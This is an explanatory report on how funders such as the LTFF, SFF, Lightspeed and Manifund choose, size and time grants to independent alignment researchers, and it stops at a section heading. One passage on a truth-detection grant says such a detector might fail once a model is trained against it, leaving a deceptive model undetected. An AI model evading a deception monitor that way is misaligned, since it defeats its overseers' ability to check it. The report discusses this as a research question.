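# What funders have learned from grants to independent and early-career alignment researchers

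## Who funds independent and early-career alignment researchers, and what have they published?

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight. This is close to the definition in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Most alignment researchers work for AI companies, universities or non-profit institutes, but independent researchers have no employer or formal supervisor and live on grants while they do their research. Since about 2018, a small number of funders have paid people to work this way. Many were early-career grantees, who had little or no published alignment research when they received the money. The funders hoped for useful results, and also that some grantees would become research leads,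 who set a research direction and direct others' work on it.

The simplest grant is a research stipend, which covers living costs in place of a salary. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which pools money from many donors, has made many of these. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe several in *April 2023*, one of the fund's payout reports (public lists of grants for a period, sometimes with the reasons for each). One was $220,000 for Alexander Turner to spend a year on shard theory, an account of how training gives an AI system its values, and on the inner workings of systems that learn by trial and reward. Another gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000, half her stipend for two years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in the field, paid the other half.

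An upskilling grant pays someone to learn the skills that alignment research needs, and the funder expects few or no research results. A career-transition grant funds a few months in which someone, such as a software engineer, can find out whether a move into the field makes sense. Some funders also support PhD students, who have a university supervisor and are independent only in their funding. Seed money goes to new groups and programmes. In June 2022, for example, the LTFF gave $316,000 to SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers. Very small grants cover a single expense, such as the $1,500 Joshua Clymer received to rent computing time for his first technical safety project (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, *May 2023 to March 2024*, 2024).

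Researchers often receive several grants in a row, and a grant to continue the same work is called a renewal. By 2024, Logan Smith, who builds tools for looking inside language models, had lived on renewals for two years, at $40,000 every six months.

### The funders

The LTFF opened in 2017 as part of EA Funds, a grantmaker that came out of effective altruism. It paid individuals, small projects and new organisations. Its money came from individual donors and larger funders, including Open Philanthropy, which supplied about 45% of it in 2022. Most of the managers had other jobs, and Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, put their usual commitment at 3 to 10 hours a week. This was partly by design. Caleb Parikh (2026), who led the fund after her, explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the LTFF relied on people who spend most of their time doing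 the kind of work they want grantees to do. The LTFF has published more about its reasons than any of the other funders, in payout reports and a public database of grants.

Open Philanthropy is far larger. It mainly gives away the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. It was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and reports giving more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its AI safety work began in 2015 and has gone largely through academic research and institutions. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* also mentions programmes that help individuals through graduate study, self-study and career exploration. Technical alignment has been a small part of the whole. In *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Transformer, a news outlet whose main funder is Open Philanthropy,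 counted about $12 million of grants for technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Coefficient Giving lists many of its grants on its website.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises a few wealthy donors, above all Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on which grants to make. Several evaluators rate the applications and software combines their ratings into an allocation, a method SFF calls the S-process. Some people can also make speculation grants, which are fast grants that one person can approve before the main round ends. SFF publishes a table after each round. The table for the second half of 2023 lists each grant's recipient, amount, donor and purpose, and for SFF's own grants the purpose is almost always "General Support" of an organisation (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). SFF also covers a wide range of subjects, and the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*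 includes themed rounds on climate change and animal welfare.

The 2023 table includes individuals because SFF added the results of another scheme, Lightspeed Grants. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, ran Lightspeed that summer, mainly with Tallinn's money, and accepted applications from people not backed by a charity. It planned to give away $5 million but recommended $9.62 million in grants. About fifty of the entries include a person's surname, among them "Payor Alignment Research" ($266,000), "Jha Agent Foundations Research" ($100,400) and "Hu Alignment Upskilling" ($10,600). For each of these, the purpose column contains only a note that Lightspeed would announce the purpose separately.

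Manifund works more publicly. People post proposals on its website, where anyone can read them and give money. Some of the money comes through regrantors, who receive a budget from a funder and choose which projects to support. Manifund's listings have ranged from the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis and Apart Research, which runs short research competitions, to five teenagers planning a circuit board that processes brain signals. Manifund grew out of Manifold Markets, a forecasting company whose three founders received $200,000 from the LTFF in February 2022 to build their first product.

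### How the LTFF grew and shrank

The LTFF's figures are the best guide to the yearly amount of this funding. In 2019 and 2020 the fund ran three rounds a year, each with around 50 applications and about $450,000 to give. Bergal replaced the rounds with rolling applications, which she considered the biggest change she pushed for. She guessed that this brought in grants that made more difference, because without the LTFF these people would have found no other funder or would have done something less useful.

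| Period | Applications | Grants | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | about $1.3M |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | about $9.1M |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 141 | $5.36M |

The first two rows are Bergal's figures from 2023, and the third comes from Zhang and colleagues. The supply of money changed between the second row and the third, but applications held steady, at roughly 70 a month and then 75.

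The FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. The fund had opened that February with money from the exchange's founders and had quickly become a large funder of work on long-term risks, including alignment. Its applicants now needed other funding. Bergal recalled that the LTFF received more applications after the collapse, that each decision became harder because less money was available overall, and that the aftermath took up the time of at least one fund manager.

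The LTFF raised its funding bar, the lowest rating at which it would still make a grant. Bergal and colleagues estimated that, if the managers' ratings were consistent over time, the fund would have turned down 28% of its grants from earlier in 2022 under the new bar. By 3 July 2023 the fund had a little under $1 million in reserve and had been spending about $1 million a month. It put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had cleared the bar. The bar peaked around September 2023 and by spring 2024 had fallen back to about its early 2023 level.

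During this squeeze, the LTFF also began to separate from Open Philanthropy, its largest backer. *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) gives two reasons: small projects relied too heavily on a single funder, and people would disagree with Open Philanthropy more readily if their money came from elsewhere. The two organisations also overlapped in staff, since Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy while she chaired the LTFF. To ease the change, Open Philanthropy promised two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million, and the donors gave enough to receive the full match.

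The LTFF made more than 820 grants over its lifetime, worth just under $35 million, according to Lowe Lundin (2026) in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. It paid out about half of that, $17.5 million, in the 27 months from January 2022 to March 2024. The managers wrote up only a few of those grants in detail, but from mid-2023 they published more about their general thinking, including posts on the kinds of grant that fall just above or just below the fund's bar for funding.

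### What the public record leaves out

The write-ups had been getting shorter for a while. EA Funds' *December 2021* (2021) attributes this to more grants and too little time, and sets out a plan to write one sentence about most future grants and more about the large or interesting ones. Bergal then stopped requiring detailed reports and relied on the database. She also let grantees ask to stay out of the public record. From January 2022 to April 2023, 52 grantees asked, and their grants made up $1.41 million (11%) of the $13.0 million the fund recommended. In the next eleven months, 13 grantees with about $530,000 between them stayed out of the record, and another 25 with about $790,000 appeared without their names. Together, these two groups received about a quarter of what the fund paid out in that period.

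Bergal explained both decisions in 2023. The managers could barely keep up with evaluating applications, and writing reports took time from that. She thought optional reporting gave the fund access to better grants, presumably because some good applicants would not have applied if it meant appearing on a public list. She described the choice as a trade-off between adding to the field's shared knowledge and making more good grants, and she had always cared more about the second. Still, she thought it a pity that so few reports had come out, and several people had told her they were disappointed. She had hoped that individual managers would keep publishing their reasoning voluntarily, but wrote that, in hindsight, this was obviously not going to happen unless she actively encouraged it.

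The LTFF had paid Turner or his team four times before its 2023 award, but only the first of those grants has a public write-up. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who evaluated the 2023 award, thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years, even though he disagreed with much of Turner's choice of direction. He used the 2023 report to give his reasoning for all of the grants at once, and apologised for lacking the space to explain how the research had changed his mind.

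Linchuan Zhang, the 2024 report's main author, had developed some doubts about anonymous grants. They were originally meant to protect people who had sensitive personal reasons for anonymity or whose work could be dangerous to publicise. He suspected that some grantees now asked for anonymity only because a public funding source can be a nuisance. He found each such request understandable but thought that together they harmed the field's shared knowledge. This was a slight change in his personal view, and another manager told him that they disagreed.

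A bigger problem with these documents is the managers' choice of which grants to explain. Zhang and colleagues discuss six of the 141 grants in their period, and Zhang warns that the six are probably unrepresentative of the average grant and certainly of the marginal one, which only just clears the bar. A funder would learn most about whether its bar is in the right place from its weakest grants, but those have the least written about them. SFF's tables cover nearly every recipient but explain almost none of the grants. Neither kind of document systematically reports what grantees did after their funding ended.

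### Where the money had moved by 2026

The largest new programme is the Alignment Project, which UK AISI, a government body, launched on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of public bodies, foundations and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI later added $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), which helped bring the first round to £27 million for 60 projects. At that exchange rate, the round was worth about $36 million, slightly more than the LTFF gave away in nine years.

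OpenAI's announcement, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, uses "independent" differently from this report, to mean research outside the frontier laboratories, the few companies that build the most advanced AI systems. That includes work by professors with permanent posts. All three winning projects that UK AISI describes are independent in this sense: one belongs to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one to economists at Yale and MIT, and one to researchers at Stanford. Individual awards range from £50,000 to £1 million.

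People without an institution could apply. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* lists "independent teams" alongside universities, start-ups and non-profits, and *The Alignment Project*, the official notice on the government's grants website, welcomes people who are just beginning to explore the subject. UK AISI reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, but its announcement doesn't show how many of the 60 awards went to individuals. The £27 million is therefore good evidence that alignment research outside the companies has more money than before, but weak evidence about the prospects of someone working alone.

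The programme may also have been a one-off. When UK AISI announced the winners, it expected to open another round in summer 2026. It has since written on the project's page, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run further academic grant schemes. Its smaller Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, takes applications only from researchers at academic institutions and non-profits.

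Parikh announced the LTFF's closure on 11 August 2026 and, speaking for himself, gave several reasons. Few others made grants in AI safety when the fund began, but by 2026 several funders had high-volume programmes, including ones for career transitions. The fund's managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them. Grants to individuals had become a burden on the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that by then housed EA Funds. Like grants to companies or for work close to policy, they are legally more complicated than grants to organisations, and they took up a disproportionate share of the charity's time and risk. Parikh noticed that he was adjusting which grants he would consider to suit the charity's operations. He thought its caution was reasonable but did not want to make that compromise himself.

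About $1 million of the fund's remaining money is seed funding for a successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund, which Lundin runs full-time. It accepts applications from individuals at any time, and its grants are typically below $150,000. Lundin accepts that most of them will return little and expects an occasional large success to make up for the rest, an approach known as hits-based giving. He emphasises new organisations, though, because he thinks the field already has plenty of fellowships, courses and upskilling grants, but too few organisations able to employ people or to absorb the large donations he expects from those who have grown rich on AI. Manifund and Lightcone Infrastructure took a similar approach in July 2026, when they began a twelve-week programme in Berkeley for founders of for-profit companies, with $100,000 on offer.

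The old LTFF managers still direct the larger share, up to three-quarters of the balance. They plan to spend it mainly through Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka launched in 2026 on the software behind SFF and Lightspeed. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, including about $5 million from Moskovitz and $10 million from Tallinn if other donors matched it. Individuals can apply, and the platform has imported recent LTFF applications with the applicants' consent. The first recommendations are due around 23 October 2026.

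The two successors differ in how much they plan to publish. Lundin has promised quarterly public reports, the first before the end of 2026, with examples of what the fund paid for and why, and totals that include the private grants. On Lightcone Commons, each evaluator decides who may read their evaluations, which Habryka intends for the other evaluators and the donors.

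## How do funders decide whom to back, and how quickly?

In 2023, someone who wanted to do independent alignment research could apply to the LTFF or Lightspeed Grants, or post a proposal on Manifund and hope a regrantor would fund it. Together, these funders and SFF used four methods to choose grantees. The methods differ in how many people must agree before a grant is made and in what those people can learn about an applicant they have never met.

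### From application to payment

At the LTFF, the chair assigned each application to one of the part-time managers. The managers turned some away without a full evaluation, which the fund calls a desk rejection. For the rest, one main evaluator read the proposal and any earlier work, contacted referees, sometimes asked an outside expert, and recommended a decision for the chair to check. Bergal described this two-person arrangement as the default in 2023. *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023) contains two differing answers from the managers. One described the same arrangement for the vast majority of grants, while the other put the usual number of raters at two or three, with more for large grants and for those close to the funding bar.

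When managers disagreed, they could vote, as they did on a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that maintains websites for newcomers to AI safety. According to Zhang and colleagues, the main evaluator strongly supported the grant, but two other managers who had looked at it in detail doubted that it met the bar for funding. The grant passed. The fund generally leaned towards yes when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, because the managers thought one person's excitement was a better sign of a possible large success than mild approval from everyone.

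The fund sometimes took a while to pay grants after approving them. Its managers recommended $13.0 million in grants between January 2022 and April 2023, and the fund paid out $12.16 million. Turner's $220,000 was among the approved grants still unpaid when Bergal and colleagues published their report.

This method is weak because it depends on what one busy person knows or can find out. For a grant on the security of new biotechnology, Zhang asked an academic in the field for frank feedback, then checked the academic's reasoning with a researcher outside academia. Both were positive, but Zhang felt he had deferred to them more than he would have liked. Bergal thought that growth had ended most discussion between managers, who by 2023 worked largely alone. If her first judgement was mistaken, there was therefore little to correct it except her own second look.

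SFF's S-process (the S stands for "simulation") involves more people. Each evaluator, called a recommender, enters a curve for every applicant showing how much good they think the next dollar would do at each level of funding. Software then simulates the recommenders taking turns to allocate money. On each turn, $1,000 from one recommender's budget goes to the applicant for whom that recommender's curves show the next dollar doing the most good, given what everyone has allocated so far. The funders set each recommender's budget. The recommenders meet, vote on which disagreements to discuss, and can change their curves until the end of the last meeting.

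Suppose two recommenders take turns allocating $100,000 each. If both put the same project first and think it can use $100,000, they each give it about $50,000 and have the other half left for their next choices. If only one of them believes in the project, it can still get the full $100,000 from that person, as long as nothing else on their list overtakes it. An applicant therefore needs one champion much more than general approval. The Survival and Flourishing Fund intends this, and warns readers that its recommendations don't represent the average opinion of the group.

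The blogger Zvi (2024), a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021 and 2024, describes the process in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*. The 2024 round had twelve recommenders, split into a main group of six and two groups of three with special themes. Each group held three or four meetings of three hours. Zvi had well over 100 applications to judge, and his decisions alone determined where roughly $1 million went. He compared the work to blitz chess. He read most applications once, and rarely spent more than 30 to 60 minutes on the phone with even the applicants he investigated most closely.

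Zvi also had to watch for applicants who gamed the curves by asking for more money. In 2021 a recommender could enter only the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money became useless, and the shape of the line between them. A larger request made the value of the money appear to fall more slowly, so someone who asked for $500,000 could get their first $100,000 more easily than someone who asked for only $100,000. Zvi wrote about this at the time, and in 2024 he saw many applicants asking for far more than they had ever spent. By then SFF had changed the software so that a recommender could assign a very high value to the first $100,000 and none to anything above it. He guessed that a larger request still helped a little, though it backfired with at least one recommender.

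Speculation grants avoid the meetings, since one person commits the money at once from a budget that SFF provides. The recommenders later rate the same application in the main round, and the higher they rate it, the more SFF adds to the granter's budget. A granter with good judgement can get back more than they spent. The recipient keeps the speculation grant whatever the recommenders conclude, and if they recommend a larger sum, SFF pays the difference.

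A single granter knows some applicants very well and has a reason to choose carefully, but can also commit money that the group would not have. In 2023 the Topos Institute, a mathematical research group, received a $70,000 speculation grant, and the recommenders later valued its work at $4,000. The top-up also depends on what the recommenders think a few months later, before most research has produced anything, so granters gain by predicting those opinions rather than the results of the research.

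By 2024, an application also needed at least $10,000 in speculation grants before the recommenders in the main round had to consider it, though any recommender could still ask to consider one with less. Zvi, who could also make speculation grants, found that this requirement greatly raised the average quality of the applications he had to read. But applicants whom no granter had noticed were usually eliminated before the main round began.

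Manifund divides power similarly, but in public. Each regrantor has between $50,000 and $400,000 to award without a committee. *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025) lists what Manifund hopes for in a regrant: a project at an early stage that needs money quickly, an opportunity that Open Philanthropy might miss, and a use for the regrantor's own expertise. Richardson's example of speed is Gavin Leech's survey of AI safety research. Leech asked for between $8,000 and $17,000, and two regrantors, Neel Nanda and Ryan Kidd, quickly gave him $9,000, enough for the basic version. Because the proposal was public, someone at Open Philanthropy came across it and added $5,000, and other donors gave $12,000. Nanda was less sure than Richardson that the grant had been particularly good.

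According to Richardson, the best argument for regranting is that regrantors can know things about people that donors don't. Evan Hubinger, a regrantor, had mentored Jesse Hoogland in MATS and later joined three others in giving Hoogland's group (later called Timaeus) its first research money. A donor could have known that Hubinger was an expert, but not what he had learned about Hoogland as his mentor. The weakness is that regrantors know most about people who are already close to them. Richardson works for Manifund, chose his examples as successes, and describes his judgements as low-confidence.

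### When the applicant has no record

The LTFF's managers often had little evidence beyond the application and other people's opinions. A manager in Zhang's discussion said they funded these applicants anyway because, for many researchers near the funding bar, the main expected benefit of a first grant was the chance that the person would prove surprisingly good at alignment research, rather than the work it paid for. The managers then had to work out how to recognise such a person early.

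The most instructive public example is a $167,480 grant to Kaarel Hänni, Kay Kozaronek, Walter Laurito and Georgios Kaklamanos to continue a project they had started together in MATS. They were extending a method, proposed by Colin Burns and colleagues, that uses a language model's internal activity to detect whether the model treats a statement as true. The method looks for a direction in that activity along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. The team hoped to add constraints by comparing two statements at a time, and to connect the method with other work on the internal workings of models.

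Thomas Larsen, the evaluator, asked whether success would help with alignment and whether this team was likely to succeed. He was lukewarm about the research itself. He thought the method might improve monitoring slightly but would fail once developers trained a model against the detector. A company could then learn that its system was deceptive but have no way to fix it. He still saw some value in the warning, since it might help persuade people to stop making the system more capable.

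The team members also lacked established research records, though they had published several papers and done reasonable work in MATS, including starting a replication of the original paper. The application wasn't very specific, and Larsen found their ideas for extending the paper in a LessWrong post. He thought the best two were reasonable but not amazing. He backed the grant after strong references from Burns, whose method the team was extending, and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had been a MATS mentor, made him "a lot more excited".

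So Larsen, who doubted the direction and knew the team had no long record, spent a six-figure sum largely on the word of two people he trusted. That may well have been sensible, since Burns was better placed than almost anyone to judge whether the team understood his method. But Larsen didn't publish what the two referees wrote, so outsiders can see that the references mattered but not why. Four people with the same idea and no contact with MATS probably couldn't have got references like these.

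Funders based other first grants on a mix of small results and references. Larsen supported $50,000 for Joseph Bloom, who studied decision transformers, models that generate actions much as language models generate words. Bloom had already worked out part of how one of them functioned and written it up well. A referee ranked him among the top three participants in ARENA, a training course for people entering the field, and called him very motivated. Larsen also considered that without the grant, Bloom would look for other funding and then for an engineering job at a safety organisation, which would be hard to get. Matthew Gray recommended $195,000 for Jessica Rumbelow to start a company, Leap Laboratories, mainly because of her MATS research on words that make language models behave strangely.

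The fund's managers ask less of applicants when the grant is small. For example, they liked Joshua Clymer's $1,500 project because it was cheap and feasible and addressed an obvious problem.

References can matter just as much for an experienced researcher whose work the evaluator can't follow. Oliver Habryka had engaged little with the central ideas in Vanessa Kosoy's highly mathematical research and could find nobody to explain it fairly simply. He relied on positive references and on her contributions to other people's online discussions, and he warned readers not to put much trust in his predictions about where the work would lead. Zhang reported that managers disagree about how much such second-hand evidence should count, particularly when none of them personally believes that a project could achieve something large.

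### How hard it became to get a grant

The LTFF's acceptance rate roughly halved between its two most recent payout reports. The first column of percentages covers all applications, and the second excludes desk rejections.

| Period | Accepted, of all applications | Accepted, of those fully evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal and colleagues) | 37.4% | 50.0% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 (Zhang and colleagues) | 19.3% | 23.7% |

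The figures imply that the managers desk-rejected about 25% of applications in the first period and 18.5% in the second. The fall therefore came entirely from applications that received a full evaluation.

The higher bar partly explains the lower rate. The managers first raised the bar in late 2022. By their own ratings, this would have excluded 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year, and a cut of that size would lower a rate of 37.4% to about 27%. They raised the bar again more than once in 2023. They also became stricter about mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally, because other funders and employers had begun to support it. Weaker applications could also have lowered the rate, but in the summer of 2023 the managers thought that applications from MATS participants, at least, were better than usual.

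A rejection from this period is therefore weak evidence against a proposal. In 2021 and 2022, the LTFF had tried to match Open Philanthropy's funding bar. By September 2023, Zhang thought the weakest grants the LTFF would still make were noticeably better than Open Philanthropy's weakest. He wrote to rejected applicants that funding decisions are noisy, that the fund had very likely made mistakes, and that anyone still excited about their project should look for money elsewhere or pursue it in their own time.

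### Whom the managers know

Rebecca Kagan, a former LTFF manager, made the sharpest criticism from inside the fund in a 2023 reply to Bergal's account of it. She wrote that managers had little time or support, so they relied heavily on personal networks and other people's impressions of applicants. They found it easy to fund effective altruists and rationalists (the community around LessWrong), she said, but were much less likely to find promising people whom none of them already knew. Lack of time also pushed them towards funding individuals, since large new organisations and unfamiliar ideas take longer to assess. Kagan had left because of other duties after FTX collapsed, and she chose not to return because she had become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with relatively little supervision.

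Zvi reached much the same view using a different method. He was most confident in an application when it had a single signal that was very hard to fake, such as a person he trusted working on the project or vouching for it, or an achievement he could verify. He readily agreed that this favours insiders. He tried to correct for it, doubted that he had done enough, and apologised to applicants whose projects might have won him over given more time. He still advised outsiders to apply, because applying takes little effort compared with what it might bring.

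Kagan's remedy was to hire managers with more time and less expertise, from a wider pool, and to give them more structure. She thought that a fair number of people could do the job well. Zhang put expertise first. His ideal chair would have deep technical knowledge, above all in alignment, because otherwise mediocre scientists or people without technical training end up setting the research agenda. Kagan's full-time generalist could speak to more strangers, but would have to ask experts to judge the research, and in a field this small most of those experts belong to the networks that she wanted the fund to rely on less. Bergal also doubted whether people doing good research should take on grantmaking at all, and admitted that this doubt hadn't helped her to recruit them.

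The managers also pointed to who applies. When asked why the fund supported so few projects from developing countries, one said that it had received few relevant applications and that he would like more from outside the English-speaking world and Western Europe. Another wanted it to be easier to enter alignment without joining effective altruism or the rationalist community, since some academics dislike both. The applicant pool is a fair but partial explanation, because a fund with a reputation for backing insiders presumably attracts fewer outsiders. Comparing acceptance rates for applicants the managers already knew and for strangers would help show whether funders favor people they know, but no funder appears to have published such a comparison.

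### Whom other funders have already refused

One advantage of networks is that funders can hear bad news about applicants through them. In August 2023, as several new funders were entering the field, *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Zhang, 2023) warned them that they might lack this information. If a fairly well-known project is still looking for money, there is a decent chance that an established funder has already considered and rejected it, sometimes for sensitive reasons. The new funder sees a promising application but not the reasons for the rejection. This is adverse selection, in which a fund open to everyone receives more than its share of people whom others have rejected.

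Zhang altered details to protect the applicants and sometimes merged cases. In one, an academic proposed what looked like a new line of research, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that the idea was already common there. In another, the application sounded promising, but the fund had paid the same person for research before and received no results or explanation. Mediocre results from an earlier grant were perhaps the most common reason on his list. A few cases involved credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data or harm to colleagues. One manager also heard from several donors who had funded a project quickly because they were confident that the LTFF would fund it anyway, when in several of those cases the LTFF had already turned it down.

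Zhang gave several arguments against publishing the reasons for rejections, which would be an obvious remedy. Some of the information is confidential, and a public write-up takes time and can look like an attack on someone with less power. Other funders might also copy a highly subjective judgement, and good applicants might stay away from a fund that could embarrass them. New funders could ask the LTFF instead, but often didn't think to.

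He was careful not to overstate the problem. He had picked the examples partly because they were interesting, and most applications are rejected simply because the managers don't expect enough benefit for the money. In one case he had worried about warning signs in an applicant's history, but another funder paid without, as far as he could tell, making the same checks, and none of his worries came true. He also saw a drawback to too much coordination. Funders who share information tend to make the same mistakes, while independent funders are less likely to all overlook an unusual but excellent project.

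A founder of Manifold Markets, speaking for Manifund, replied that the examples had made him a little more inclined to check with the LTFF, but that he didn't expect Manifund to spend much on the problem. He likened this kind of funding to early investment in start-ups, where missing the one great company matters far more than backing 99 duds. Another commenter objected that an investor can lose only the money invested, while a grant can do harm, for example by paying someone with poor judgement to handle dangerous information.

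The founder answered with a hypothetical set of 100 projects, in which one is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth nothing. Funding all of them gives +600, ignoring the cost of the grants. A careful funder who avoids all four bad projects does better only if they also have more than a 60% chance of picking the good one. If instead two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, funding everything gives −1,000, and careful filtering is clearly worthwhile. He believed that the first case was closer to the truth, and that the best projects often look unpromising at the start. He said Manifold itself had looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied for one of its early grants.

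Nobody in the exchange had data on which case is closer to reality. But adverse selection may be a smaller problem for grants to individual researchers than Zhang's worst examples suggest. A participant in a later discussion pointed out that paying one person to do a project is usually much less risky than putting them in charge of an organisation, and that other funders are less likely to have already looked at a small project. Bergal, who worked at both the LTFF and Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2023 that only around 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to an Open Philanthropy programme.

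### Waiting for an answer

From January 2022 to April 2023, the LTFF's median response time was 29 days. Bergal put the mean over the fund's whole history at 54 days and noted that it was very unstable. A mean so far above the median suggests that a minority of applicants waited a very long time, though the two figures cover different periods. In September 2023 the fund still promised on its website to answer within eight weeks, and typically within four.

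Bergal blamed the fund's structure and took a fair share of the responsibility herself. The part-time managers had no real boss at the fund, so nobody could count on them to work regular hours. Her switch to rolling applications made this worse because managers had to track many separate deadlines all year instead of preparing for one busy period per round. Managers also left often, and she spent more time on applications whose evaluators were new. The collapse of FTX then added to the workload. She had become a bottleneck on the fund's decisions, and she changed the application form to warn applicants that the fund might miss their deadlines.

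A commenter in Zhang's discussion objected that the average presumably included many easy decisions, and that applicants could pass the promised date and still have to send several emails to learn what was happening. Zhang accepted the criticism and said that as a manager he had often felt the same. Caleb Parikh disagreed, saying that the fund had evaluated more than 1,000 applications in 16 months, mostly with part-time people, and that he had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy and SFF. An experienced non-profit fundraiser guessed that two months was faster than 80% of institutional funders. Another defender blamed the delays on a fivefold rise in the volume of grants, but the critic replied that the rise had lasted long enough for the fund to adapt.

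JJ Hepburn, who ran AI Safety Support, which both the LTFF and SFF had funded, thought much of this argument missed the point because certainty matters more to applicants than speed. He wrote that someone who expects a decision in 30 days and gets it in 35 is worse off than someone who expects it in 90 and gets it in 85. Publishing averages doesn't help, since an applicant who has waited five days past the median still can't tell whether anything has gone wrong. He had lost a lot of sleep over one decision and wondered when it would be rude to send another reminder. A core reason he closed the organisation was that he didn't want to be an applicant again. Others then told him privately that, after bad experiences, they had never reapplied for grants they had once held, and some had left the field.

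This is a selected group, as Hepburn acknowledged, because he heard more bad stories after he announced the closure. But people who give up quietly don't appear in a fund's response times. He proposed that funders return to fixed rounds, with a decision date late enough to be "embarrassingly achievable". The reply was that some of the most valuable grants need an answer within days and others take far longer to evaluate, so fixed rounds would delay the easy decisions and force funders to reject good but difficult applications. Hepburn agreed that these needs conflict and thought separate funds should serve them. Applicants to a single fund that tries to do everything can't know what to expect.

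### Lightspeed Grants

Habryka designed Lightspeed partly in response to these complaints. He had made grants for more than five years at the LTFF and SFF and thought both the decisions and the applicants' experience could be better. When the round opened in June 2023, he promised a form that would take one or two hours and an answer in 30 to 60 days, around the start of August. Applicants in a hurry could opt into venture grants, Lightspeed's name for speculation grants, and hear back within 14 days. Members of SFF's speculation programme would make these from their existing budgets. For the main round, Lightspeed recruited about five evaluators and used a version of the S-process. When several evaluators wanted to fund the same project, the software split the cost between them, which left each with more to spend on their next choices.

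Lightspeed received about 600 requests. Applicants' default requests totaled around $150 million, and their maximum requests totaled $350 million. Habryka found $15 million to $20 million of proposals that met the bar he had used for SFF and the LTFF, and guessed that he could have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time. Lightspeed ultimately recommended $9.62 million, about 6% of the default total and well below the amount Habryka thought worth funding.

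Hepburn later complained that decisions had taken much longer than expected. He thought it unwise to name a fund after speed when all the other funds were failing at it, and odd to use the S-process, which in his experience had never been quick, for something meant to be fast. He still viewed the round mostly favourably, because it had been fairly quick overall and Lightspeed had communicated well, and he wanted to see it run again.

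Habryka replied that he had misunderstood both schemes. Venture and speculation grants were by far the fastest way to make funding decisions that Habryka knew of, and everyone who needed a fast answer had heard within two weeks whether they would get such a grant. Habryka said Lightspeed had made its main decisions at the deadline or perhaps a week or two later, then reversed some rejections after more money arrived.

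These accounts conflict less than the exchange suggests. SFF's table splits the Lightspeed grants into two instalments, and some recipients appear only in the second. "Carey AI Safety Research", for example, is listed with $191,000 in total and nothing in the first instalment. If these recipients were funded from the late money, some of them would have been rejected on time and given a grant later. An organiser could fairly count that as a decision on time even if the applicant fairly considered it late.

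Lightspeed never published its own list of grants. Its organisers said a retrospective might appear soon, but none seems to have followed. Habryka explained in forum replies why there was no second round. Five evaluators received $20,000 each, and the work took about eight months of Lightcone's staff time, much of it his own. He thought running such rounds regularly would cost about $500,000 a year, and few donors wanted to pay for the administration. Open Philanthropy had told Lightcone it would fund only the work on LessWrong. Lightcone was also facing a lawsuit from FTX, which Habryka said didn't combine well with giving away millions of dollars.

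## How large should a grant be?

An appendix to the 2023 payout report by Bergal and colleagues describes how LTFF managers decided the size of a grant. Parikh, who directed EA Funds, wrote the appendix at the request of the fund's legal team, so it is partly a defence of amounts that look large compared with those in the rest of the non-profit sector.

The manager first estimated what the applicant would earn for similar industry work in the place where they planned to do it, and took about 70% of that. If the applicant had asked for roughly this amount, the manager left the request unchanged. If the request was far off, the manager considered changing it based on the applicant's track record and other circumstances, and was more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one. The fund's chair and Parikh then reviewed the amount. Parikh called the 70% a heuristic and said that managers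 used it especially for new, unproven grantees.

He tied pay to industry salaries because many grantees could easily get jobs in technology or finance, and some could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI company. He expected smaller grants to push some of them into those jobs, where he thought they would do less good. A grant also comes without health insurance, an office, operations support or much job security, though the fund generally expected its grantees to work full-time.

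Paying 30% less than industry saves money, and Parikh and Habryka also wanted it to discourage "grifters". Habryka worried about people who apply because they expect less supervision than in a job and think they can get away with little visible progress. He also wanted a fairly objective standard, so applicants could work out a reasonable request without a long negotiation.

The discount deters such people only if the manager correctly estimates their industry pay. Suppose a manager thinks an applicant could earn $150,000 and offers $105,000, but the best job the applicant could get pays $90,000. The grant then pays $15,000 more than the job would. Managers probably found industry pay hardest to estimate for newcomers, for whom they used the rule most often.

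### The addition for self-employment

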